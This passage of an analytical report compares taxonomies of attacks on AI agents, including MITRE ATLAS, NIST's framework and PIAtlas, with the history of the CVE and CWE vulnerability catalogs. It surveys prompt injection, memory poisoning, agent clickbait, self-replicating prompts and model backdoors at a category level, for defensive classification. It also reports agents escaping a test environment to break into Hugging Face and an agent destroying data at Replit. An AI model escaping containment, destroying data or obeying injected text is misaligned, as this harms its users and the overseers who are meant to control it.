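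By release 5.0.0, ATLAS had 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques and 33 case studies. The number of techniques had roughly doubled in the four years to September 2025, and it rose by about half in the next eight months. Vectra AI gives 84 techniques for November 2025, and AICSR's *MITRE ATLAS* (2026), an automated reading of MITRE's data file, gives 101 for May 2026.

Much of the new material concerns agents, and a good deal of it came from Zenity, which keeps a public list of attacks on agents called the AI Agents Attack Matrix. In 2025, Zenity and MITRE adapted 14 of the matrix's techniques and sub-techniques for ATLAS. Several of these make lasting changes. For instance, an attacker can plant false information in an agent's memory to affect later conversations, or alter a configuration file to affect every agent that shares it. Other techniques help an attacker find useful targets, such as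 by finding out which tools an agent has or which kinds of incoming message will trigger it.

Zenity also contributed to the first update of 2026. One technique from that update, "AI Agent Clickbait" (AML.T0100), targets agents that browse the web for a user. The attacker designs a page that leads the agent to click a button or copy and run malicious code. Unlike ordinary clickbait, the attack can be invisible to people, because the instructions may be in parts of the page that only software reads.

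MITRE investigates some cases itself. In February 2026 it published an analysis of incidents involving OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can complete tasks without continuous human supervision. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) describes how the team matched the incidents to ATLAS and drew the attacks as flows from one technique to the next. The team then looked for chokepoints, which are techniques that adversaries rely on. If three different attacks all need the agent to accept a new tool without approval, requiring approval would stop all three, even though they begin and end differently. A ranked list of separate risks can't be used to find chokepoints like this, because it doesn't show how the steps connect.

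The move to monthly releases should make such work more useful. Cunningham and Dotter report that MITRE has also made it easier for outsiders to submit material and produced its first rapid response report on an emerging incident. But with the faster schedule, a company's mapping to ATLAS can go out of date within weeks, so the company should record which release it used, as it should with OWASP's codes.

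### Gaps in the record

#### Who contributes

ATLAS depends heavily on a small number of contributors. Release 5.0.0 had 112 techniques and sub-techniques. The 14 from the work with Zenity made up an eighth of the catalog and all but one of the new techniques in that release.

Zenity helps write ATLAS and has a commercial interest in customers using it to choose products. It tells security leaders that buyers increasingly check whether a vendor's products match ATLAS techniques, and it calls this kind of alignment a "procurement signal". That interest doesn't make the entries wrong, and anyone can check them by reading the definitions and trying the attacks. A vote about which risk matters most is harder to check. The bigger concern is that the list may omit attacks that no contributor studies.

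The wider group of contributors reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Cunningham and Dotter name 16 companies that took part in the MITRE project, which added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies. The named companies include banks, security firms, a hospital company and Microsoft, but not OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which are in a good position to see how people misuse their models. MITRE can still use what those three publish, and it cites Anthropic in an entry on services that resell access to AI models. In February 2026, MITRE created an independent advisory council for ATT&CK to protect that catalog's integrity (MITRE, 2026). A similar body for ATLAS would be sensible, particularly if buyers start to treat ATLAS as a purchasing standard.

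#### Attacks that nobody reports

MITRE can't record an attack that the victim keeps secret, as when a company quietly removes a poisoned tool. SesameOp became a case study because researchers had published their findings. Readers therefore can't tell from ATLAS's data whether the number of realized techniques for LLMs and agents is low because attackers rarely use the other methods or because victims don't notice or report them.

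OWASP's vote has some advantage here because a practitioner who has seen a confidential incident can vote for the risk without revealing the details. However, nobody else can check the evidence behind that vote. Outsiders can check more of the evidence behind ATLAS, but only what someone was willing to publish.

#### Attacks that spread between agents

ATLAS has its roots in 2021, but it now also covers attacks that spread from one agent to another. In March 2025 MITRE added "LLM Prompt Self-Replication" (AML.T0061), in which injected text makes a model repeat that text in its own output. Another model that reads the output may then follow and repeat the instructions too. The July 2026 release rates the technique as demonstrated. That release also includes the tactic "Lateral Movement", added in October 2025, for attackers who move from one part of an AI environment to another. The tactic's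 description names agents as valuable targets because they often have more permissions than ordinary users.

Self-replicating text is only one way for an attack to spread. OWASP's agent list has one heading for forged or altered messages between agents and another for faults that spread through connected systems. Such faults don't need an attacker, so they fit poorly in ATLAS.

#### Failures without an adversary

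That is the most serious limitation, and MITRE can't remove it by collecting more cases, because every tactic in ATLAS is an adversary's goal. The Replit incident had no attacker, though the name of one technique, "Data Destruction via AI Agent Tool Invocation" (AML.T0101), seems to describe it. Using that label would suggest there was an intruder, but without it an analyst has no ATLAS entry for the main event.

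The Hugging Face incident of 2026 is a harder case. Agents that had escaped from a test environment broke into the company's systems. Lorica (2026), in *I keep thinking about these 17,600 attempts*, cites the investigators' reconstruction of about 17,600 agent actions over four and a half days, and notes that recent incidents of this kind mostly exploited familiar weaknesses, such as accounts with too much access. ATLAS lists techniques that cover much of this, including the use of valid accounts and the search for badly stored passwords. Defenders could detect these actions the same way whether a person or an agent took them. The tactics are harder to apply, since they require an analyst to attribute an adversary's goals to the agent.

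The US government has started to plan for such failures separately. *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) describes ten voluntary practices that NIST, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the National Security Agency published in October 2026. They cover how to prepare for, detect, respond to, recover from and report rogue-agent incidents. A company that follows this advice will still need names for what went wrong. If there was no attacker, it will have to find most of those names outside ATLAS.

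## The case for deriving categories from a model of the system

ATLAS can include an attack only after someone has made it work, at least in a laboratory. Other catalog makers start from a description of an AI system and ask how an attacker could interfere with each part. If the description is right, the categories can cover attacks that nobody has reported yet. Gaps are also easier to see when a catalog combines two sets of categories in a table. An empty cell marks a combination with no known attack, and a red team can look for one before a criminal finds it.

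For example, MITRE added "Agentic Resource Consumption", which covers attacks that waste an agent's computing power, to ATLAS in March 2026. NIST's taxonomy had a place for these attacks a year earlier because it lists indirect prompt injection under each kind of damage it can do, including making a system unavailable. MITRE already had a general technique for running up a victim's costs, so the delay matters less than it seems.

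Derived catalogs start from different properties of an attack. NIST's groups attacks by what the attacker wants and controls. Others group them by which component the attack reaches, which defense it gets past, or how the attacker builds the text.

### What the attacker wants and controls

NIST's taxonomy, AI 100-2, is the work of Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*. They separate predictive systems, which classify or forecast, from generative ones, which produce text or images. For generative systems they distinguish four objectives:

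- **Availability:** the attacker wants to keep other people from using the system.
- **Integrity:** the attacker wants the system to produce what the attacker chooses.
- **Privacy:** the attacker wants restricted information.
- **Misuse:** the attacker wants to get around limits on what the model will produce.

The next question is what the attacker must control. The attacker may control the training data, the model itself or an outside resource that the model reads, or may only be able to send queries. In EchoLeak, the objective was to breach privacy, and the attacker controlled an outside resource, the email. The index of attacks also has a fifth heading, "Supply Chain Attacks", which describes a route rather than an objective.

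One technique can serve several objectives, so the index repeats it. Prompt injection appears under all four objectives, and indirect prompt injection under the first three. Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu (2025), in *Securing AI Systems*, a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, argue that such overlaps make the taxonomy less useful to practitioners. They point out that "Indirect Prompt Injection" and "Misaligned Outputs" describe identical attacks with different objectives. They instead sort attacks by technical method into eleven types, and their type for prompt injection corresponds to six NIST entries.

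The repetition helps a company see what someone who can edit its documents might achieve. The numbering is harder to defend, because prompt injection has the same number under every heading while model poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the model itself, has three. A team that counts its findings by NIST number will therefore split model poisoning across three categories but keep prompt injection in one.

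Kiribuchi and colleagues also list two attacks they could not find in NIST's taxonomy, code injection and adversarial fine-tuning. NIST leaves attacks that resemble ordinary hacking to other taxonomies, which may explain why code injection is missing. NIST's diagram of generative AI attacks includes "fine-tuning circumvention", but the index has no entry for it.

Vassilev and colleagues don't claim that NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* is complete. They derive its categories from a model of the attacker and draw on the literature to cover the most widely studied and currently effective attacks. The March 2025 edition is still the latest.

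### Which component the attack reaches

A designer who knows that an attack threatens privacy still has to decide where to put the defense. Layered schemes try to answer this by dividing an agent into components and sorting attacks by the component they reach. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, takes this approach in MAESTRO, its framework for threats to agents. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, proposes the Layered Attack Surface Model, which has seven layers:

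| Layer | Part of the system | Example of a threat |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation | The trained model | A backdoor hidden in the model |
| Cognitive | Planning and reasoning | A false premise that changes the plan |
| Memory | Stored and retrieved information | A poisoned document |
| Tool execution | Tools and their results | Instructions hidden in a tool's result |
| Coordination | Messages between agents | A jailbreak that spreads from agent to agent |
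| Ecosystem | Installed packages, models and MCP servers | A malicious MCP server |
| Governance | Logs and oversight | Harm that nobody can trace to a cause |

Chu puts two components in different layers only if a defender monitoring one would need extra equipment to detect an attack on the other, and the controls that work for one do not apply to the other. For example, Chu puts the Postmark email theft in the ecosystem layer, where the remedy is to verify a tool before installing it. A flaw that let attackers run code through GitHub Copilot goes in the tool execution layer, where the remedy is to isolate what a tool returns. Chu notes that both would be "Insecure Plugin Design" under OWASP, but that heading comes from OWASP's 2023 list and does not appear in later editions.

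The model also sorts attacks by the time between planting and harm. An attack may do its damage at once, later in the same session, or in a later session through the agent's memory. In the slowest class, the cause is in the AI model's training, or the agent's behavior drifts without any single planted instruction. Attacks through memory are hard to investigate because no single session contains evidence of both the planting and the harm. The drift category can cover some failures that involve no adversary. ATLAS has no category for such failures, and NIST explicitly excludes them.

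Seven layers and four time classes make a grid of 28 cells. Chu placed 116 papers on it, some in more than one cell, for 144 placements. Only nine fell in the six cells that combine the last three layers with the two slowest time classes. Chu argues that these cells also hold the most severe threats, such as hidden collusion between agents. The counts support the claim that researchers have neglected these cells, but Chu gives no comparable measurement of severity.

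Chu also offers a proof that a defense at one layer cannot stop an attack at another. Let *d* be a defense that reads only data from layer *i*, and let *a* be an attack whose malicious content exists only in layer *j*. The attack changes nothing that *d* can read, so the probability of detecting *a* is the same with *d* as without it.

The logic is sound, but it depends almost entirely on the assumption that the content stays in one layer. Instructions hidden in a tool's result reach the model as text, so a filter on all text entering the model, which Chu counts as a foundation-layer defense, could check them. Chu accepts that defenses combining several layers can do better, and that dangerous attacks often cross layers. The proof is a good reason to ask what each defense can inspect, but it doesn't establish that a company needs seven separate defenses.

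### Which defense the attack gets past

Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026), in *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, combine two questions in one table. Their four rows are things an attacker may aim at, and their six columns are the defenses that an attack gets past. The team, from the security company Palo Alto Networks, took the rows from STRIDE, an older checklist of threats to ordinary software. It defines each column by the defense that would stop the attack if it worked perfectly:

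- **Instructional:** the model always gives its developer's instructions priority.
- **Persuasion:** safety training holds up against deception and social pressure.
- **Obfuscation:** the system can decode every disguised form of a text.
- **Cross-modal:** safety measures work as well for images, audio and video as for text.
- **Indirect injection:** the model always distinguishes outside material from instructions.
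- **Model internals:** the design protects the model's inner workings.

To fill the table, the team started with 932 research papers from a public database of attacks on language models. They used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to extract every named attack that works on a deployed model, leaving out attacks on training. This produced 6,366 mentions. After merging different names for the same thing, they had 2,521 attacks, which they sorted into a tree of categories with 507 leaves, the most specific categories. Each leaf then went into one of the 24 cells:

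| Target | Instructional | Persuasion | Obfuscation | Cross-modal | Indirect injection | Model internals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing safety training | 78 | 108 | 125 | 53 | 0 | 13 |
| Hijacking the system or its tools | 9 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 45 | 0 |
| Stealing information | 10 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 13 |
| Disrupting the service | 13 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 7 |

Another rule separates the first two rows. An attack belongs in the first row if it succeeds when the model writes something harmful, such as the code for a virus, and in the second if it succeeds only when the model does something, such as running the code. The distinction is useful because a content filter may stop harmful writing, but harmful actions call for limits on what the agent can access.

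The team wrote 106 of the 507 leaves themselves, as placeholders for attacks that no paper in the collection mentioned, such as hiding instructions in a calendar invitation or in audio. A derivation ought to predict new attacks, but readers can't tell how many of these were new. The main text describes them as either documented elsewhere or derivable by reasoning, while an appendix describes all of them as documented. Since the team has released the full list, a fairer test would be to check in a year or two how many placeholders later papers have filled.

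The scheme is also less of a pure derivation than the table suggests. Iyer and colleagues report that the columns came from groups they had noticed among the attacks, and that they chose the rows and columns to cover everything in their collection, so everything in it was bound to fit. They did check against one outside source, an independent survey of attacks on agents. Their collection lacked 18 of the 26 relevant attack papers the survey cited, but every technique in those 18 was already in the tree because other papers had cited it.

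### How the attacker builds the text

PIAtlas, the taxonomy of prompt injections by Damianakis and Psounis, covers less ground but has the most explicit derivation. They hold the attacker's request fixed, for example that an assistant should forward some meeting notes, and ask what else in the text an attacker could change to make the model comply. To answer this, they describe a model's handling of an instruction as six decisions. It reads the text, works out where the text came from, ranks it against its other instructions, considers any reasons given for obeying, checks whether the request suits the situation, and settles on a form for its answer. They stress that this is a simplified account of how models behave and not of how they are built. Each decision depends on one part of the text, and each part gives a class:

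| Class | What the attacker changes |
|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | The instruction itself, for example by presenting it as a step in the user's task |
| Structural spoofing | The apparent source, by imitating the format of trusted messages |
| Obfuscation | How easily a filter can read the text, for example by encoding or translating it |
| Social engineering | The reason to comply, such as a claim of authority or urgency |
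| Scenario framing | The situation, such as a fictional world or a new role for the model |
| Output coercion | The form of the response, for example by forbidding a refusal |

The classes are divided into 34 techniques and 131 sub-techniques. An attack can belong to several classes because the labels apply to pieces of its text. Damianakis and Psounis find instruction manipulation and social engineering in EchoLeak. PIAtlas doesn't label the image that carried the data out or the trusted Microsoft service, because it leaves out how the text arrives and what the attacker wants. It wouldn't label the Postmark theft either, because the thief didn't need to inject any text.

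Damianakis and Psounis call their six classes a heuristic approximation and have published a rule for adding a seventh. A new class must meet four conditions:

1. It works by changing something that none of the six classes covers.
2. Nobody can describe it as a technique of an existing class without misdescribing how it works.
3. It recurs in at least three independent public sources or disclosed incidents.
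4. It has its own kind of defense, different from the defenses against the other classes.

A candidate that fails either of the first two conditions becomes a technique or sub-technique. Two classes would also merge if models were found to handle both parts of the text in a single decision. This makes the scheme easier to prove wrong than most, because a critic knows what to look for.

However, the last two conditions are somewhat hard to reconcile with the case for derivation. A new mechanism found by only one laboratory would be left out until others reported it, much as it would be in a catalog of observed attacks. If nobody had a defense against it, it would apparently fail the fourth condition, even though defenders would have the most reason to worry about it.

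The evidence that six classes are enough is also weaker than it looks. Damianakis and Psounis examined 44 earlier schemes and none needed a seventh class, but every injection contains an instruction, and a text that fits no other class goes under instruction manipulation. An annotator can therefore always label an unfamiliar trick, and it would be recognized as a new class only if somebody suspected that the label missed what was distinctive about it.

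### Empty cells and missing rows

The matrix by Iyer and colleagues has five empty cells, so it allows a direct test of the claim that derivation exposes gaps. One is for stealing information by indirect injection, which fairly describes EchoLeak. Iyer and colleagues treat this cell as a gap in their collection of papers, yet they match two existing benchmarks to it because both test for this kind of theft.

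This is probably because each leaf can occupy only one cell. Many of the leaves for indirect injection describe a place where an attacker can hide text, such as a web page or a file, and 45 of the 49 went into the hijacking row. An attacker could use the same web page to steal data, but the matrix can't record both uses. NIST avoids this problem by listing indirect injection under both privacy and integrity.

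Known attacks fit two more of the empty cells. One cell is for disrupting a service with images, audio or video. The collection included altered video that made a model produce over 200 times as much output, but the team had classified such attacks in neighboring cells. The other cell is for bypassing safety training by indirect injection. Attackers have done this by hiding a persuasive or disguised message in outside material. This gets past two defenses at once, but the matrix has room for only one.

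Two cells remain. An attack in the first would manipulate the inner workings of an agent already in use, which few outsiders could do. An attack in the second would steal information with an image or a recording, which again requires getting past two defenses. An empty cell is therefore a reason to recheck the classification before reporting a gap.

A threat that the model leaves out is a bigger problem, because there isn't even an empty cell to show the gap. Iyer and colleagues dropped two of STRIDE's six kinds of threat, spoofing (pretending to be someone else) and repudiation (denying an action that nobody can prove), as irrelevant to attacks on a deployed model. OWASP's agent list includes forged messages between agents, and its earlier guide included actions that nobody can trace. A forged message still fits in the matrix under whatever it achieves, but an untraceable action has no obvious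 row. It would fit the governance layer in Chu's model.

The choice of system model can also change which research areas appear neglected. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026) divides an agent into four layers: perception, brain, action and interaction. It counts prompt injection as an attack on perception and finds that only 4.7% of 85 papers concern the action layer, which includes the misuse of tools. Chu puts indirect prompt injection in the tool execution layer and finds that layer well studied. A research funder would therefore get conflicting answers from the two surveys about whether tools are neglected. Both classifications are reasonable, since the malicious text often comes in through a tool and works by changing what the language model takes in.

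Leaving papers out of a survey can also create gaps. Chu's search excluded most conference talks by hackers, vendors' advisories and red-team reports, where attacks on tools and software supply chains might well appear first. Chu acknowledges this, and also acknowledges including 26 recent papers specifically because they addressed thinly covered cells. The remaining gap is more convincing because Chu looked for papers to fill it.

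### Whether people apply the categories in the same way

Even a good model is of little use as a common language if two people put the same attack in different categories. Iyer and colleagues tested this by having two experts independently classify a sample of 115 attacks. The experts chose the same cell for 86.1% of the attacks and the same leaf for 70.4%.

Some agreement happens by luck, so the team also calculated Cohen's kappa, which corrects for it:

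κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of cases the annotators agreed on, and *p*ₑ is the share they would have agreed on by chance, given how often each of them used each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance. With two labels, each used half the time by both annotators, they would agree on 50% of cases by chance, so 86% agreement would give a kappa of 0.72. With 507 leaves, chance agreement is close to zero, so kappa is 0.70, almost the same as the raw agreement. For the cells, kappa is 0.84.

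The team also gave 200 attacks to a second AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, with the same instructions that Gemini had received:

| Level | Agreement between two people | Kappa | Agreement between two AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 rows | Not reported | Not reported | 94.5% |
| 24 cells | 86.1% | 0.84 | 80.5% |
| 507 leaves | 70.4% | 0.70 | 63.0% |

The experts' agreement figures may be somewhat inflated, because they were judging labels that Gemini had already assigned, and reviewers tend to agree more when they see a suggested answer. In most of their disagreements, one expert accepted Gemini's leaf and the other proposed a more specific one. Claude, which had no suggested label, agreed with Gemini less often. The experts also had different standards, since one accepted 92% of Gemini's labels and the other only 72%.

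The experts chose different cells for six of the 15 attacks in the sample that disclosed information and for four of the 15 that disrupted a service. The location of these disagreements matters because the matrix has few leaves in those rows, so a handful of different decisions could change which cells look empty. The two AI models' labels mostly matched on the attacker's target but differed on which defense the attack had bypassed. This is understandable, because a disguised message that also flatters the model gets past more than one defense.

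Iyer and colleagues reply that their main use of the matrix, an audit of benchmarks, doesn't depend on these labels, because they placed the benchmarks themselves by reading the documentation. They add that the broad patterns hold whichever AI model does the sorting; nearly all indirect injection, for example, leads to hijacking under both models. They also concede that their categories are design choices and that other divisions would give different coverage figures. Their reply is a good defense of conclusions about whole rows and columns, but not of conclusions about a single cell.

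The other schemes have had less testing. Chu assigned all 116 papers alone and does not claim that any cell count is more accurate than plus or minus one paper. EchoLeak, for example, is hard to place because it could belong to the memory layer, since Copilot retrieved the malicious email from a store of documents, or to tool execution, since the email was outside material with hidden instructions. In unclear cases, Chu's rule is to choose the lower layer, which here is memory. Hossain and colleagues had a second reviewer and report a kappa of 0.88, but on only 15 papers.

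For PIAtlas, the AI model Claude Opus 5.5 labeled 8,663 records, and Damianakis labeled 300 of them without seeing the model's labels. The two sets of labels matched with a score of 0.97 out of 1 on the six classes and 0.92 on the techniques, using a measure that falls both when the model misses a label and when it adds one. These scores are high, but the measure doesn't correct for chance. Just over half of the records come from established benchmarks, and 99% of those carry the label for instruction manipulation, so much of the agreement on classes is easy to reach. Damianakis had also helped to design the taxonomy. The result therefore shows that the model can apply the categories as one of their designers intended, but not whether someone who hadn't worked on the taxonomy would read the definitions the same way.

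Damianakis and Psounis acknowledge that with only one annotator they can't measure agreement between people, and that they haven't compared different families of AI models. They reply that every label comes with the words that justify it, and that they have published all the labels, quotations and instructions so that others can check them. They also base their findings mainly on the six classes, where the labels are most reliable. A second person who had no part in designing the taxonomy could relabel the same 300 records, which would show with little work whether people agree on the labels.

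## The case for stable identifiers and root causes: CVE and CWE since 1999

Analysts who disagree about an attack's category can usually still agree that they are looking at the same attack. CVE, launched in 1999, relies only on that narrower agreement. It lists each known software flaw under a number with a short description and leaves classification to others. CWE, which classifies the mistakes behind the flaws, followed seven years later.

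Numbering flaws before classifying them has several advantages. A number is useful as soon as someone assigns it, because a scanner, a news report and a vendor's repair notice can then refer to the same flaw. The number also stays the same if the flaw is reclassified, so when Microsoft corrected EchoLeak's CWE label, nobody had to refile anything that used its CVE number. People who later build a classification can test it on a large set of numbered cases.

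### One flaw with three names

In the late 1990s MITRE used security tools from several vendors and wanted to combine their results. *Towards a Common Enumeration of Vulnerabilities* (Mann and Christey, 1999) gives the example of a 1991 flaw in NFS, a system for sharing files over a network. An outsider who guessed an internal file reference could access the files. One vendor's database listed the flaw as "nfs-guess", and another vendor's scanner reported it as "NFS file handle guessing check". A public advisory covered it together with other flaws under the title "SunOS NFS Jumbo and fsirand Patches". Someone had to read all three descriptions to see that they matched. MITRE couldn't work out how many NFS flaws there were, because its sources had 4, 6, 13 and 20 NFS entries.

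The classifications of the time were little help. Bishop and Bailey (1996), in *A Critical Analysis of Vulnerability Taxonomies*, wanted a taxonomy of flaws to work like the one in biology, where two animals of the same species always end up in the same group. They classified two flaws under three existing schemes and found that each scheme allowed more than one answer, depending largely on the point of view. Suppose a program copies a long message into too small a space in memory and ends up running part of the message as code. Someone who studies the program will say that it failed to check the message's length, while someone who studies the operating system may say that the system failed to keep data apart from code. Both are right, and a taxonomy that has a class for each mistake provides no way to choose between them.

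Mann and Christey proposed listing the flaws without classifying them. They compared this to chemistry, where Lavoisier and three colleagues listed the 33 known elements in 1787, more than 80 years before Mendeleev arranged them in the periodic table. They thought security specialists knew enough to list the flaws but not enough to agree on how to classify them. Each entry would need only a unique name and enough description to tell it apart from the others.

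CVE's designers still had to make some decisions about classes, because even a plain list needs a level of detail. "Buffer overflow" was too general to be one entry, and every individual fault in every program was too specific. They chose a level in between that most scanners already used.

The CVE list also reduced the number of crosswalk tables needed to match vulnerability databases. Matching *n* databases directly requires maintaining a table for every pair, or *n*(*n* − 1)/2 tables. With a common list, each database needs only one table, for a total of *n*. Ten databases would need 10 tables instead of 45.

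Mann and Christey admitted that matching entries through a common list loses some precision, and defined three relations to limit the loss. An entry can equal a CVE entry, subsume it (cover it along with other flaws) or intersect it (share some of its characteristics). The first two relations carry over from one table to the next. If the advisory subsumes a CVE entry and that entry equals "nfs-guess", then the advisory subsumes "nfs-guess". Intersection doesn't carry over, because two entries that each overlap with a third may have nothing in common.

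That last point makes it hard to link the catalogs of AI attacks in the same way, because most of their headings overlap only partly. For example, "Excessive Agency" in OWASP's list and "AI Agent Tool Invocation" in ATLAS share some cases, but neither contains the other. A central list of such headings would support few reliable inferences, and a central list of individual flaws would support more.

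### From a draft to a standard

By April 1999, MITRE had a draft CVE list of 663 entries. *The Development of a Common Enumeration of Vulnerabilities and Exposures* (Baker, Christey and colleagues, 1999) describes how MITRE compiled it from scanners, an intrusion detection system, a vulnerability database and a hacker site's collection of attack programs. The draft made it easier to compare tools, which had previously taken a great deal of labor. One product covered 30% of the entries, another covered 41%, and the public advisories covered 14%. MITRE could also see which of the hacker site's attacks the tools would miss.

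An editorial board of vendors, academics and other specialists then voted on the entries. According to *CVE* (Rijo, 2026), the public list opened in September 1999 with 321 entries, about half as many as the draft had.

Some vendors were unconvinced. Doty (1999), in *RE*, a message to a mailing list on firewalls, quotes Marcus Ranum, who thought CVE might be a good start but doubted that his team would adopt it soon. They would have had to add more than 500 items to the list first. Ted Doty, who worked for ISS, the company behind "nfs-guess", complained that customers could not browse the list. Aylward (1999), in *RE*, quotes his example of a customer who wants to see all the high-risk checks for FTP, a method of transferring files, but CVE had no structure for this.

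Baker and colleagues acknowledged that leaving out categories "drastically reduces the direct utility" of the list, but accepted this to reach agreement. They still needed some categories themselves to get through more than 650 candidates. The board sorted the candidates by operating system and basic type and voted on groups of similar ones.

Vendors adopted CVE quickly. Route Fifty's *Mitre publishes a dictionary of security threats* (2000) reports that companies announced compatible products as soon as the list came out. The US government then gave vendors a commercial reason to support it. According to the security company Tripwire, NIST recommended in 2002 that federal agencies prefer tools that use CVE numbers, and the Defense Information Systems Agency required the numbers in its security products in 2004.

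### What counts as one flaw

A numbering system needs a rule for when to assign one number and when to assign two. The first board called its rules "content decisions", and default passwords were one of the hard cases. Manufacturers shipped dozens or perhaps hundreds of products with a well-known account and no password. An entry for each would make the list unwieldy, but an administrator couldn't tell from a single entry which password to change. Baker and colleagues considered it impractical to number each case separately.

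CVE now decides whether two mistakes get separate numbers mainly by whether one could be fixed without fixing the other. Two mistakes in the same product can therefore get separate numbers, while a mistake in a shared software library gets only one, even if hundreds of products include the library.

CVE numbers were less permanent than the program's founders had planned. At first a new flaw received a candidate number such as CAN-1999-0345, and the prefix changed to CVE if the board accepted it. The program dropped the separate prefix in 2005. The format also had only four digits after the year, which limited it to 9,999 flaws a year. Since 2014 the program has allowed longer numbers, and by October 2026 it had reached CVE-2026-109618. Each change meant work for anyone whose software expected the old format.

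A larger change came when MITRE, which couldn't examine every report itself, authorized other organizations to assign numbers within an agreed scope. Many of these CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) are software vendors. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026) reports 502 CNAs at the end of March 2026, when the list had about 327,000 records.

Under this arrangement, people who know the product make the decisions, but a vendor now often decides whether a report about its own software gets a CVE number and how to describe the flaw. A CNA of last resort can handle flaws outside every other CNA's scope.

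### The start of CWE

CVE's internal groupings became the starting point for CWE. By 2005 companies were selling tools that search a program's code for security mistakes, but buyers had no common terms for comparing them. CVE's groupings were too coarse for this, as Martin, Barnum and Christey (2007) explain. CVE's analysts could treat all buffer overflows as one category, but a tool has to recognize many variants, and a buyer wants to know which ones it finds.

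*The Case for Common Flaw Enumeration*, by Martin, Christey and Jarzombek, describes how MITRE's team then sorted flaws from CVE by type of mistake. The team picked more than 1,400 varied examples from nearly 13,000 flaws and grouped them into 290 types under 28 main headings. It built the categories from examples because earlier taxonomies either covered a narrow technical area or were too theoretical to describe real products.

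According to MITRE's *History*, the first release of CWE in 2006 combined this material with several existing taxonomies from industry and academia. MITRE added hardware design mistakes in 2020. The chemistry analogy held up reasonably well, although the arrangement took seven years instead of 80 and has needed constant revision since.

#### One flaw at four levels

Martin and colleagues planned three tiers: hundreds of detailed types for toolmakers, a few dozen groups for developers and five to ten broad classes for managers. CWE ended up with four levels of abstraction. CVE-1999-0003, one of the first flaws in CVE, shows how these levels work. An attacker could take full control of a Unix machine by sending an overlong message to its ToolTalk service. The message overflowed a space on the stack, the part of memory where a program keeps track of what to do next.

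| Level | CWE entry | What it adds | Use as a label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pillar | CWE-664, Improper Control of a Resource Through its Lifetime | The program mishandled a resource | Discouraged |
| Class | CWE-119, Improper Restriction of Operations within the Bounds of a Memory Buffer | The resource was a block of memory | Discouraged |
| Base | CWE-787, Out-of-bounds Write | The program wrote past the end of the block | Allowed |
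| Variant | CWE-121, Stack-based Buffer Overflow | The block was on the stack | Allowed |

All four labels are accurate, but only the lower two give a programmer a good idea of what to look for. MITRE therefore tells people who label flaws to choose the most specific entry that fits the root cause, preferably a base or a variant. It also marks each entry to show whether labelers may use it. MITRE added this guidance because labelers kept choosing broad entries, or entries that described the damage instead of the mistake.

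Even with the guidance, two people can reasonably choose different CWE entries for the same flaw. CWE-120, which covers copying data without checking its size, could also fit the ToolTalk flaw. It describes the copying error, while CWE-121 describes where the data ended up.

#### Several arrangements of the same entries

MITRE addressed the problem that Bishop and Bailey had raised by letting the same entry appear in more than one arrangement, or view. MITRE's *Training Materials* name two main views, one for research (CWE-1000) and one for software development (CWE-699). The research view puts "Out-of-bounds Write" under the abstract pillar in the table, while the development view puts it under "Memory Buffer Errors", a heading that programmers will recognize. The entry has the same number and definition in both views. MITRE has since added views for particular audiences, including one in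 April 2026 for weaknesses in AI products.

Views help people find an entry, but they don't show how well an outside list matches it. In 2008 the CWE researcher Mark Loveless examined how three other collections had been matched to CWE. MITRE reports that he needed ten categories to describe how well they matched, whereas Mann and Christey had hoped to manage with three relations.

#### How a ranking depends on its method

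MITRE also ranks the most dangerous weaknesses in a yearly Top 25. The early editions relied on surveys of experts, much like OWASP's lists. Since 2019 MITRE has calculated the ranking from CVE records, by multiplying how common a weakness is by how severe its flaws are on average:

score = 100 × *F* × *S*

Here *F* is the number of flaws with that label, rescaled so that the most common weakness gets 1 and the rarest gets 0. *S* is their average severity, also rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

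For years, MITRE converted every label to the nearest entry in a smaller set before counting. In 2025 it began counting the labels without converting them. MITRE's *News & Events* (2026) describes the change as a move toward reflecting what people had actually assigned. Suppose 1,000 flaws involve writing past the end of a block of memory, with 500 labeled "Out-of-bounds Write", 300 "Stack-based Buffer Overflow" and 200 "Heap-based Buffer Overflow". If the smaller set contains only the first of these entries, the old method counts all 1,000 flaws under it. The new method counts only 500 there and counts the other two labels separately.

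The real list changed in the same direction. SecurityWeek's *MITRE Releases 2025 List of Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Vulnerabilities* (2025) reports that Out-of-bounds Write fell to fifth place and that buffer overflow entries joined the list. We can't tell from the ranks alone whether programmers changed their habits in the meantime.

The 2025 CWE Top 25 list used 39,080 CVE records. MITRE first sent the data to CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) to check, according to its *2025 CWE Top 25 Methodology* (2025). This was sensible because a careless label directly affects the ranking under the new method.

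#### CWE 5.0

The release of October 28, 2026 is the largest revision of CWE's structure in years. It has 956 weaknesses, 16 of them new, but the more important changes are to the way MITRE records them:

- An entry can now name its "dimensions", the aspects of a mistake that it focuses on, such as a behavior, a resource or a type of technology.
- A link between two entries can name the dimensions on which they differ. "Stack-based Buffer Overflow", for instance, differs from "Out-of-bounds Write" in the resource affected.
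- MITRE can mark two entries as overlapping.
- An entry can refer to stages in the development of AI or hardware that don't match the usual stages of a software project.
- "Categories" are now "groupings", because people kept confusing them with classes.

With the first two changes, MITRE writes down the classification axes that labelers previously had to guess from an entry's wording. Labelers who disagree about the ToolTalk flaw could see that one is describing a behavior and the other a location in memory, but they would still have to decide which to record.

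Some of the changes will break software that reads the old format. MITRE therefore published version 4.21 the same day, with as much of the new content as the old format can hold, so users don't have to switch immediately.

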